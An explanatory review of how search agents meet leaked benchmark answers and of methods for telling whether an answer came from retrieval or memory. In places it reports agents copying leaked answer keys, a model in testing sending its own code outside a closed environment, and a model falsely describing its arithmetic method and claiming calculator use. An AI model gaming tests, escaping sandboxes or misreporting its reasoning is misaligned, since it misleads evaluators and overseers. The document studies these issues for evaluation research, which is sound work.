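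Wang and colleagues compared the agent's accuracy on questions with and without each kind of leak. The agent was less accurate on questions with metadata leakage than on those without it in MedQA (88.03% versus 92.78%) and MedMCQA (86.12% versus 90.24%), but more accurate on them in the other four tests.

An agent may answer an easy question after one search, but it keeps searching when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to meet a suspicious address. The group with leaks can therefore contain more hard questions, so we can't conclude that suspicious addresses made the agent worse at MedQA. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups are equally difficult, and the MedQA result is a good reason to doubt this.

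A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a test has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and leaks occur on 80 of the easy questions and 120 of the hard ones. A leak raises accuracy from 95% to 100% on easy questions and from 60% to 75% on hard ones.

| | Easy, correct | Hard, correct | All, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a leak | 80 of 80 | 90 of 120 | 170 of 200 (85%) |
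| Without a leak | 684 of 720 | 48 of 80 | 732 of 800 (91.5%) |

The leak helps on both kinds of question, yet the group with leaks scores 6.5 points lower. If the experimenters blocked the source and ran the same 200 questions again, the agent would get about 148 right, and its score would fall from 85% to 74%. That drop would show that the leak had helped, even though the first comparison made it look harmful. Han and colleagues' result for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA follows this pattern, since the leak had no visible benefit until they blocked the site.

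The same weakness affects Wang and colleagues' main estimate, that contamination can raise a score by up to 4%. This estimate appears to come from the HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.83% overall and 20.78% on questions without metadata leakage. But the judge found explicit answers for only three of those 149 questions, which can change the score by at most about two points. Missed leaks and differences in question difficulty may each explain some of the gap. Subtracting the two MedQA scores in the same way would imply that contamination lowered the score by 1.5 points.

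Explicit leaks show a more consistent benefit. On MedMCQA, the agent was right on about 95% of the 507 questions with an explicit answer, compared with 84.37% of those with only a suspicious address. If its accuracy on the 507 questions would otherwise have been 84.37%, the leaks added about 2.6 points to its overall score. If it would have been 72.47%, the agent's average without search, they added about 5.4 points. Rerunning the 507 questions with the leaked pages blocked would measure the gain directly.

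### How soon a right answer follows a leak

The trajectory also records when a leak occurs, so Wang and colleagues looked for its effect within a run by comparing the agent's tentative answer at that step with its answer at the next. When the leak was an explicit answer, accuracy rose from 7.69% to 89.74% on MedQA and from 19.25% to 79.45% on MedMCQA. The starting figures are low partly because the researchers counted a step without a tentative answer as wrong. Agents do not always improve after a search. On MedQA, accuracy fell from 48.44% to 30.94% at the step after a suspicious address appeared.

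Some agents briefly chose the wrong option after finding the answer key. Websites may list the options in a different order from the test, so the letter marked correct on the page can be wrong in the test. Wang and colleagues found that the agent could correct itself after one or two more steps. Such an error is useful evidence of copying, since a model that had reasoned its way to the medical answer would have little reason to pick the website's letter.

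The researchers also used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical statisticians developed to study how long it takes until an event such as death or recovery. Here the event is the first correct answer, and each step of the agent counts as a unit of time. At each step, the analysis considers only the runs that have not yet reached a correct answer and asks how likely they are to reach one now. This rate is called the hazard. The Cox model relates it to the leaks that have occurred so far:

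```
h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))
```

h₀(t) is the hazard at step t without any leak. Each x is 0 until its kind of leak occurs and 1 afterwards, and the β values measure how strongly each kind is associated with success. The hazard ratio for a leak is exp(β). A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 2 means a correct answer arrives at twice the rate. For example, if an agent has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer at the next step, a ratio of 4.21 raises this to about 19%.

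The table gives the estimated hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals for explicit answers.

| Test | Metadata | Question context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 0.45 | 0.78 | 2.21 (1.54–3.18) |
| MedMCQA | 0.62 | 0.72 | 2.27 (2.03–2.53) |
| MedQA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 4.21 (2.89–6.13) |
| MedXpertQA | 0.85 | 2.99 | 2.49 (1.53–4.05) |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 1.06 | 0.94 | 8.92 (2.46–32.35) |
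| Medbullets | 0.78 | 1.10 | 2.20 (0.99–4.86) |

Explicit answers are followed by faster success on all six tests, although the interval for Medbullets just includes 1. The largest ratio, for HLE, is also the least certain because it depends on five leaked steps in three questions. The ratio of 2.99 for question context on MedXpertQA is almost meaningless because that kind of leak happened only once on that test.

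The model accounts for timing but still compares different questions. Most of the metadata ratios are below 1, which again suggests that suspicious addresses appear more often when a question is hard. If explicit leaks are also more common on hard questions, the ratios in the last column are too low. They could also be too high, because a question that many websites have copied is more likely to be in the agent's training data, and the agent may have been about to answer it from memory.

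On four of the five tests with enough cases to analyse, once the agent had found the wording of a question, it was between 2.5 and 6.7 times as likely to find the explicit answer at a later step. The estimate for the fifth test, HLE, was 2.12 and too uncertain to interpret. Software that monitors a test could therefore stop or redirect an agent when the text of the question first appears in a search result, before the agent finds the answer.

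### Commercial agents and the pages they visit

Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. They compared each question with the pages on the agent's list of visited URLs, then checked by hand whether a page also contained the answer. Gemini Deep Research had visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions, compared with 9 for Step Deep Research and 0 for Valyu Deep Research.

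The result for Gemini looks very different from Han and colleagues' finding a year earlier that Google's agent almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The product had changed since then, and the two studies used different tests. Wang and colleagues also looked for the question on pages from any site, so they could catch an exam-preparation site that a check for Hugging Face addresses would miss.

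Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so the leaks can't have added much to its score, even though it encountered them constantly. A list of web addresses also doesn't show which part of a page the agent read or what it had already concluded. The figure of 60 therefore counts exposures to leaked answers and shouldn't be reported as the number of answers Gemini copied.

Wang and colleagues think Step's search tools may find fewer English test pages because they are more oriented towards Chinese. Valyu seems to search selected sources, such as the medical research database PubMed, which don't include exam-preparation sites. But when Wang and colleagues tested Valyu on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which are based on PubMed articles, leaks appeared in most cases. They report the rate as 78% in one place and 65 of 100 in another. The agent is supposed to answer a research question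 in this test, so it is natural to look for the original study's abstract, and a person with access to PubMed would probably open the same page.

### Remedies and their costs

Blocking known sources is the most direct remedy, but a thorough blocklist takes a lot of work. For its HLE tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocks 73 addresses in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. The list covers all of Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, HLE's own website, study sites, individual research papers and two posts on X. It also includes archive sites and a translation service, because an agent could use them to open a blocked page under a different address.

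Anthropic further restricted the page-opening tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. In internal testing, a model with an unrestricted tool could send its own code through public websites and have it run outside the closed test environment. All these restrictions also block some legitimate material, since an archive site holds copies of millions of pages that have nothing to do with HLE.

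Because a blocklist can contain only sources that people have already noticed, Anthropic also has Claude Opus 5 read every transcript and flag answers that seem to come from HLE material. Confirmed cases count as wrong. This prevents a model from gaining by copying, but it can make the score slightly too low, since the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak. Rerunning the question with the newly discovered page blocked would be fairer but would take more compute.

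Han and colleagues likewise recommend several layers of checks: address filters, a search for question text in the retrieved pages, and review by models and people. Automated review is affordable, since Wang and colleagues spent $221 on their judge, or about three cents for each of the 6,803 questions in their main experiments. Running the agents can cost far more per question. Gemini Deep Research alone cost $200, and the researchers tested commercial systems on only 200 questions in total because a full comparison would have been too expensive.

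Test makers have tried to protect their material at its source, with limited success. Many include a canary string, a distinctive code that lets developers recognise test data and remove it before training. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which the uploader had removed this string. Restricting access also failed, because one person with access can create an open copy. Wang and colleagues want data agreements to forbid redistribution, but an agreement binds only the people who accept it and does not remove existing copies.

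A private test avoids most of these problems. According to Scale Labs, HLE's makers keep an additional set of questions unpublished to guard against training contamination and manipulation. But outsiders can't check those questions for errors and have to trust whoever runs the test. An agent may also leak a question by pasting part of it into a search engine, which leaves the text in another company's records.

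Another option is to replace the live web with a fixed collection of pages. Wang and colleagues suggest giving all agents the same closed collection, so that differences in their scores come from the models and their reasoning. El Lahib and colleagues recommend web snapshots with reliable dates, though they did not test how well these work. Someone still has to remove test material from the collection, and tests on a closed collection can't measure how well an agent finds current information on the open web. Han and colleagues think developers should be testing this ability in search agents anyway, and recommend test sets designed for finding information online, such as BrowseComp.

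Both groups want developers to publish more of their agents' trajectories so that outsiders can look for leaks. But published logs can contain the test questions and answers, and later agents may find them. Han and colleagues acknowledge this risk but released their complete logs on Hugging Face. They also asked for several copies of HLE to be removed or gated, which protects the test but may prevent anyone from reproducing their rates.

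## Search agents that may already know the answer

A search agent can send real queries, read relevant pages and cite them correctly even when the model could have answered from memory. For example, an agent may search for the opening date of the Forth Bridge and link to the right page, although it would have answered 1890 without searching.

Researchers investigate this either by switching off search to see what the model can answer alone, or by running a substitution test on the pages the search returns.

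### What a model can answer alone

In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) ran the first kind of experiment while studying which parts of a search system need a large model. In their system, a main agent breaks a question into smaller ones, sub-agents look these up in a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and an answering model writes the final answer from the sub-agents' reports. They wanted to vary the main agent and the sub-agents but keep the answering model the same.

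An answering model that already knew the answers could give them even when the reports were poor, which would hide the difference between good and bad searching. A July 2026 paper therefore tested two candidate models on 3,869 questions without retrieval. DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The experiment used Qwen, the weaker model, because its own knowledge would interfere less with the results.

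They also ran single agents with search on the same questions:

| Model | Exact answers without retrieval | Exact answers with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 36.65% | 37.24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.58% | 31.38% |

Search added 12.8 points for Qwen but only 0.6 for DeepSeek. The study specifies V4-Flash for the DeepSeek result with search but not for the one without, and the two results are comparable only if both come from that version.

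Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. When a language model graded answers by meaning instead, it accepted 57.89% of the answers DeepSeek gave with search. So DeepSeek could probably answer more than 36.65% of the questions from memory.

Cai and colleagues take DeepSeek's score as a sign that its training data overlaps with the tests, but the questions ask about facts in Wikipedia, which a model can learn without seeing the tests. They also conclude that Qwen's correct answers depend on the reports it receives. Qwen's lower score makes this more likely but does not prove it, since Qwen could answer almost one question in five from memory.

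Before this test, they had removed 256 of the original 4,125 questions because the main agent answered them without searching. Of these, 182 came from PopQA, a set of simple questions about single facts. Many of the remaining questions could also be answered from memory. DeepSeek got more than 1,400 of them exactly right without retrieval. An agent's decision to search is therefore poor evidence that it needed to.

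### Comparing the two runs question by question

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions once with search and once without. The results of this invented test fall into four groups:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without search** | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| **Wrong without search** | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| **Total** | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The agent answered 38 questions correctly without search and 64 with it. It got 30 questions right only with search and 4 only without it. The other 34 of its 64 correct answers with search were to questions it could also answer alone, so more than half of its successes are weak evidence of research skill.

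We can't tell from the table where the agent got its answer to any one of those 34 questions in the run with search. A correct answer without search shows only that memory was enough, and the agent might still have read the date off the page when it could search.

The 30 questions that the agent got right only with search are better evidence that the search helped, but some of these results may be due to chance. If a model recalls a fact in half its runs, and search makes no difference, it will be right with search and wrong without it a quarter of the time. Repeating the runs reduces this problem. If the model fails ten times without search and succeeds ten times with it, the search almost certainly contributed something, though this could be a useful page, a hint that helped the model recall the answer, or a leaked answer key.

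Many studies publish only the two totals, which leave the four groups largely undetermined. Totals of 38 and 64 are possible if the agent got as few as 2 questions right both times or as many as 38:

```
max(0, 38 + 64 − 100)  ≤  right both times  ≤  min(38, 64)
```

DeepSeek's nearly equal totals could therefore hide a real effect. Search might have corrected several hundred answers and spoiled almost as many.

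Search can lower a model's total score. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader. With these tools, Qwen3-8B rose from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a set of tasks designed for agents with tools, but fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on the science questions of GPQA. When the model reasoned before acting, it still scored 4.5 points lower on GPQA with the tools than without them. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored only one point lower under the same conditions.

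Żywot and colleagues attribute the drop to retrieved material overriding correct memories. This is plausible, but the totals alone can't confirm it. The drop would be the same if the tools made 5% of the answers wrong and corrected none, or made 20% wrong and corrected 15%.

### When models choose to search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, studied how five commercial models decide whether to search. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was too recent to be in the models' training data. Each question included the option "Not enough information to answer". An ideal agent would answer the general questions directly and search for the news.

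GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast came close to this. They searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On almost half of the news questions, it chose "not enough information" without trying the search tool, which could have supplied the information.

The wording of the question affected whether the models searched. More than half of the news questions contained a clue about time, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the general questions. Grok searched on 99% of the news questions with such a clue and 77% of those without one. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 98% and 82%. Some searches that seem to show a model recognising the limits of its knowledge may therefore be responses to words like "latest".

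A measurement fault made the fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, appear to search every time. The researchers' program recorded a search whenever Gemini's response contained at least one candidate answer, which every response did. They noticed the fault and excluded Gemini from their comparisons. They had not kept the raw responses, so they checked the other models' search indicators only by reading the code.

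The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku also looks doubtful. The program recorded searches on 64% of the news questions, but in most of these cases Claude chose "not enough information". In 31 of them, it said the date was in the future or fictional, which suggests that the search results never reached the stage that produced the final answer. Before drawing conclusions from a search rate, an investigator should compare a sample of the recorded searches with the actual queries and results.

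Such studies show only whether an agent searched, not whether it needed to. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving the same model each question on which it had searched and telling the model to answer from memory. If the model answered correctly, the search was labelled unnecessary. An agent called Search-R1 searched on every test question, though by this standard it could answer 27.6% of them without searching. Its developers had rewarded correct answers in training and had not penalised unnecessary searches.

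Lin and colleagues score these decisions with a measure that combines two rates:

```
precision = searches rightly skipped / all searches skipped
recall    = searches rightly skipped / all questions answerable from memory
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Search-R1 scores zero because it never skips a search. Lin and colleagues trained their own agent, AdaSearch, to first assess whether it can answer from memory. Using a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, it scored 54.0 out of 100. Its precision was 45.1%, so when it decided to rely on memory, it was wrong more often than right. The measure also favors agents that skip many searches. An agent that never searched and could answer 27.6% of the questions correctly from memory would score 43 by this formula, although Lin and colleagues list such an agent at 27.6.

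They also used automated graders to find out how often an agent reflects on the decision in its reasoning trace. The graders, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read trajectories for 500 questions and checked two things:

1. Did the agent explicitly reason about its own knowledge before deciding whether to search?
2. Did it state whether that knowledge was sufficient?

Search-R1 met these criteria in 7.4% of trajectories according to GPT and 7.0% according to Claude. AdaSearch met them in 44.2% and 48.0%, respectively. AdaSearch marks its decision with special tags, which might have influenced the graders, but GPT's rate was still 40% after the researchers removed the tags.

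In AdaSearch, if the model writes "yes", meaning that it knows enough, the software tells it to answer from memory, and if it writes "no", the software gives it the search tool. But the reasoning before the "yes" or "no" may not be what produced that decision, and after a "no", the agent can run a search and still give a remembered answer. The graders can therefore find trajectories in which the agent discussed its knowledge, but they can't determine where the final answer came from.

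### Citations added after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalization for cases in which the model already has an answer and then looks for a document to cite. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software retrieves documents and places them in the model's input.

Some systems are designed to write an answer first and then run a separate search for supporting documents, so the citations cannot show where the answer came from. Other systems have the model write the answer and citations together. Those citations may show where the answer came from, but this is not guaranteed.

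Wallat and colleagues derive two conditions that a faithful citation should meet:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in a different way, such as by using another document or its memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

Their experiment tests the second condition on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real users' questions from the Natural Questions set, each with five short Wikipedia passages. They then took a phrase of typically two to four tokens for which the model had cited a passage, added the phrase to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" with no sentence around it supports no claim, so the model should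 not cite the altered document for it.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The low rate for random documents suggests that the model does more than match words. But when a document is already on the right subject, a few stray words are often enough to make the model cite it. Khan and Bhuyan later found the same weakness in other models, at lower rates.

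In the experiment by Wallat and colleagues, Command R+ cited 57% of the deliberately altered documents. That is not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful, so their summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness overstates the result. The result also does not show that the answers came from memory. Command R+ may have read the fact in the original passage, written the answer from it, and then cited the altered document as well. The format that Cohere recommends makes this easy, because the model first writes the answer without citations and then writes it again with them.

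The model repeated the original phrase in only 63% to 70% of the new runs. For random documents, it did so in 936 of 1,344 cases, and the 12% is a share of those 936. The wording often differed even after a change that should have been irrelevant, which makes any comparison of two runs harder to interpret.

### Removing, altering or swapping a page

A substitution test checks the answer itself. For the Forth Bridge, there are three simple ways to run one.

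| Change | If the answer stays 1890 | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the page | Memory or another page was enough | The agent probably needed the page |
| Alter the date to 1893 | The agent ignored the page, or read it and rejected the date | An answer of 1893 came from the altered page |
| Swap in a page about another bridge | Memory or another page was enough | The agent needed the right page, or the wrong one confused it |

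An unchanged answer alone can't prove that the original citation was unfaithful, because a sensible model may reject a false page. If a page claims that the Forth Bridge opened in 1690, the model may reject the claim and keep the date from its memory. It has still used the page in a sense, since it read and evaluated the claim. The first of Wallat and colleagues' conditions allows for a model that responds to an altered document by falling back on its memory.

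Abbas and colleagues' results with false dates suggest that small, believable changes reduce this problem. The reasoning trace may also help, for example if the agent writes that the page must contain a misprint. But a model can reject a date without writing down why.

A changed answer is also ambiguous. If the agent answers 1893 after the page's date is altered from 1890, the page can evidently determine the answer when it conflicts with memory. In the original run, however, the page and the memory matched, and either could have been enough, so there may be no single correct answer about which one the agent used. It therefore helps to test the agent both without the page and with the altered date. If it answers 1890 without the page and 1893 with the altered one, it knew the date but gave priority to what it read.

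A rerun also differs from the original run. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, whatever the page contains. Two runs will then disagree in 32% of cases by chance:

```
2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32
```

Experimenters therefore need control runs with the original page. If the agent answers 1890 in 19 of 20 control runs and 1893 in 15 of 20 runs with the altered page, the page clearly affects its answer. One run of each kind would be much weaker evidence.

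After receiving an altered page, an agent may search again and find the true date, and a live website may have changed since the original run. The experimenter can restore the trajectory up to when the page arrived, insert the altered version, and serve every later page from a saved copy. The experimenter must also remove the original reasoning after that point. If the trace still contains "The page gives 4 March 1890", the model can copy the date from that sentence, and the page will look irrelevant to the answer.

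### Measuring the effect of many sources

A long search may return a hundred sentences that could have influenced an answer. Removing them one at a time requires a hundred runs and can still miss the cause. If two sentences give the same date, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random groups of sources to find the ones that caused the model to write a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misread a sentence and wrote something false, the method should identify that sentence, which an ordinary check for supporting evidence might miss.

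For each trial, a list v records which of the d sources remain, with 1 for a source that the experimenter keeps and 0 for one that they remove. The method then works as follows:

1. Choose v at random, so that each source has an even chance of staying.
2. Calculate f(v), the probability that the model would write its original answer from the remaining sources.
3. Convert the probability to log odds, which can take any value and are easier to fit with a straight line.
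4. Repeat this for many random choices of v, then find the weights w that best predict the results.

```
f(v) = P(original answer | question, sources kept in v)

log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )  ≈  b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + w_d v_d
```

A large positive weight means the original answer is more likely when that source is present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to fit a model for 98 sentences.

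Suppose pages A and B both give the bridge's opening date. The model writes 1890 with 95% probability if it has at least one of the pages and 5% probability if it has neither. In log odds, these are about 2.94 and −2.94.

| Page A | Page B | Probability of 1890 | Log odds | Prediction of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 95% | 2.94 | 4.42 |
| Kept | Removed | 95% | 2.94 | 1.47 |
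| Removed | Kept | 95% | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Removed | Removed | 5% | −2.94 | −1.47 |

Removing one page at a time gives each page an effect of zero. An ordinary linear fit to all four rows gives each page a weight of 2.94, because it includes the case in which both are missing. The predictions in the last column are only approximate, because adding two weights can't represent a rule that either page alone is enough.

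Now suppose the model also remembers the date. The probability stays at 95% in every row, and both weights fall to zero. Memory acts like a third page that the experimenter cannot remove. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present the zero weights as the desired result, since a statement that comes from training should not be attributed to a source. But the weights would also be zero if the model had read the date from page A and could also have recalled it. A low score therefore shows only that the model could have answered without the page, not that it didn't use the page.

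ContextCite avoids some of the problems with reruns because it calculates the probability of the original wording instead of having the model write a new answer. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so it works best with open models. In tests on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, it predicted the effects of removals better than several simpler methods. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in a document as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases. However, a hidden instruction is easier to trace than a familiar fact, because the model would have been unlikely to produce the attacker's answer without it.

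Later methods reduce the cost. *AttriBoT* (2024) estimates the effect of removing each source, partly by using a smaller model to discard unimportant sources first. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use information that the model already produces as it writes. A language model contains many components called attention heads, each of which gives different weights to earlier parts of the text. A simple average of these weights is an unreliable guide to influence, because some heads are much more informative than others. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

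```
score of a source = Σ over heads ( θ_head × attention to that source )
```

The researchers remove random pieces of text from a set of training examples and choose the values of θ that best predict the effects. They can then score a new answer without removing any text. AT2 performed about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every answer, using a fraction of the computation.

AT2 can also score the sentences of a model's own reasoning, which is useful for search agents. If an answer depends strongly on the reasoning sentence "The page gives 4 March 1890" and hardly at all on the page itself, the date may have reached the answer through the reasoning. An investigator then has to find out where the model got the date when it wrote that sentence. The score predicts how removing a passage would affect the answer, so it doesn't solve the problem of an answer that the model also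 knows from memory.

### Looking for the source in the model's activations

When a model's memory and a document agree, the output may be the same whichever one the model used, but its internal activity might still differ. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for patterns in these activations.

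Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's activations with and without a document in its input. They subtract one set from the other at the last token and measure how far the activations have moved in a chosen direction:

```
shift in a layer = (activations with document − activations without) · direction
```

A classifier combines the shifts from several layers and predicts whether the document was in the model's training data. The researchers tested nine models, the largest with 32 billion weights, on 250 Wikipedia passages each. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the classifier would rank them correctly 71% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Methods that use only how predictable the text is to the model scored 55% to 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

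Yu and colleagues state that their method does not identify the source of an individual answer. A model may have been trained on a page and still take the answer from the copy in its context. It may also have learned the fact from other pages without being trained on that one.

The classifier might also be partly detecting the age of the passages rather than whether the model had seen them, because those in the training data date from before 20 March 2017 and the others from after 1 February 2018. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with passages on more closely matched topics, the results changed by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes a difference in topic a less likely explanation, but the passages still came from different periods. The signal also disappeared on another benchmark, MIMIR, which the researchers consider confounded.

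They also added random noise to groups of layers, which made the classifier less accurate. They take this as causal evidence that those layers help carry the information. But the experiment measured the classifier's performance, so it does not establish that the model uses the same information when it answers a question.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to identifying the source of an individual answer. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether an answer came from the document or from memory. In one test, on examples unlike the probe's training data, they put a false statement before a question whose true answer the model knows. They label the answer as coming from the document if the model gives the false answer and from memory if it gives the true one, and they ignore all other answers.

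A probe could appear to work by detecting only whether the input contains a document, so the researchers designed several tests to expose such shortcuts. In one, they pair a question that the model can answer from memory with an irrelevant paragraph. In another, the paragraph contains the exact words of the right answer in an unrelated context, so a probe that only looks for matching words should fail. A further set mixes answers from documents with answers from memory.

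The test with false statements gets its labels from conflicts between the document and the model's memory. When the two agree, as in the original Forth Bridge example, the output doesn't show which one the model used. An investigator has to assume that a probe that passes this test also works in those cases, because there is no independent record to check it against. That assumption may be wrong, since the model may process contradictions differently. Tracing the model's computation step by step might help, but it is much harder than training a probe.

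### Values that exist only behind the tool

A planted-value test avoids the problem because the model can't have learned the answer. The experimenter creates a random value, stores it where only the tool can reach it, and asks the agent to report it. For example, a test database might contain an invented booking with the six-digit code 482915. If the agent gives the right code, it almost certainly used the tool, because a random guess would be right once in a million attempts.

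This test works even when the provider hides both the reasoning and the tool-call log. The experimenter can choose a new code for every run, so a later model can't memorise the answers from a published copy of the test. But they have to check that no other file, message or error report contains the code, since the agent might otherwise find it without using the tool properly.

Recent news is a convenient substitute, but people and models can often guess the answers, so a right answer does not prove that the model searched. One of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. The unit and the size of the fall suggest gold. When their five models answered news questions without any search tool, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The models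 could decline to answer, though, so they probably attempted the easier questions.

Questions based on news also have errors that a planted value avoids. Some of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions refer to "the article" without naming it, so no search could reliably find the answer. Others have answers that were true only on the day of publication, such as the date of a share price's highest point in the past year.

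An agent can't recall a planted value from memory, so testing with one doesn't show whether the agent would use its search results when it could also answer from memory. It may retrieve every booking code perfectly, then ignore its search results when a user asks about a famous bridge. A good research agent also sometimes has to decide which of several pages to trust and reject what it finds, but copying a code requires no such judgement.

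Experimenters can restore the choice between memory and the page by planting a random but believable value in a page about a real subject. If they give the Forth Bridge a different opening year in each run and the agent's answers match those years, the page is determining the answers. However, the page then contradicts the agent's memory, so an agent that keeps answering 1890, the real year, may have ignored the page or recognised that the page was wrong.

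## A model that adds one way and explains another

A model can attach a correct citation or calculation to an answer it recalled from memory, so the written steps may lead to the right answer without having produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by examining the network's internal activity as it answered short questions.

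In one test, the researchers asked for 36 + 59 in a single word, and the model answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools, claiming to have added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But inside the network, one group of components had estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

The model used no tool, so there was no log to compare with its explanation. The arithmetic in the explanation is also correct, so someone who read only the conversation would have no reason to doubt it.

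### How circuit tracing works

The researchers used a method called circuit tracing. A language model passes text through a series of layers. Some parts of each layer, the attention heads, move information between positions in the text. Other parts, made of units called neurons, process the information at each position. Lindsey and colleagues considered the neurons hard to read directly because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated functions. They proceeded in four steps:

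1. They trained a substitute for the neurons. It reproduces roughly what the neurons do, but uses 30 million components called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers labelled a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, a feature that responds to mentions of Texas gets the label "Texas".
2. They ran the substitute on a single prompt. Since it does not match the original model exactly, they added correction terms to make up the difference. They copied the attention patterns from the original and kept them fixed.
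3. They traced which features feed which, from the words of the prompt to the next piece of output. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. The result is called an attribution graph.
4. They returned to the original model, suppressed a group of features, and observed whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The fourth step is necessary because the graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output in a different way from the original.

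In one example, the researchers had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered Sacramento. If it had only memorised a sentence linking Dallas with Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California.

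However, the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. The model was combining two remembered facts and using a shortcut at the same time. Even an investigator who can see the internal activity may therefore find that a single answer had more than one source.

The study also helps to explain how invention can resemble recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features, active by default, that represent being unable to answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppresses them. By changing such features directly, the researchers could make the model act as if it knew something it did not. They found evidence of a similar failure without any interference, when the model was asked to name a paper by a particular author and invented an answer. It apparently recognised the author's name and wrongly treated this as a sign that it could answer.

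### The two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main paths, which worked in parallel:

```
size:         about 36 + about 60        →  about 92
last digit:   ends in 6 + ends in 9      →  ends in 5
together:                                →  95
```

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, because the other path supplies the exact last digit.

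The model gets the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9 in a step that works like a lookup table of one-digit sums, which it memorised in training. Its answer therefore combines recall with computation, although the trajectory contains only the number 95.

The same feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a case where most readers would have assumed pure recall. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted 1995 as the year of publication. Features for a journal founded around 1960 were active too, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the addition feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the model had been calculating at least the last digit of the year.

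Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false explanation of 36 + 59 to the way models learn. A model learns to add as training adjusts its weights until its sums come out right. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people have written, and nothing in this process makes its explanations match the method it uses to add.

The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A reasoning trace usually comes before the answer. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have used those words to work out the rest. The example is therefore good evidence against trusting a model's later account of how it reached an answer, but much weaker evidence against trusting the reasoning it writes before answering.

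### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also examined working that came before the answer. They compared three cases:

| Task | What the model appeared to do | What the graph suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | Calculate it | The model used the square root of 64 |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | Use a calculator | It guessed |
| Find the same cosine, then multiply by 5, after the user suggests that the result is 4 | Calculate the cosine, then multiply | It divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine |

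In the second case the model had no calculator, so its claim to have used one was false, like o3's claims about running code. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph, but the graph is incomplete, so they could not rule one out. The model may have used general knowledge, such as the fact that a cosine is often close to 1 or −1.

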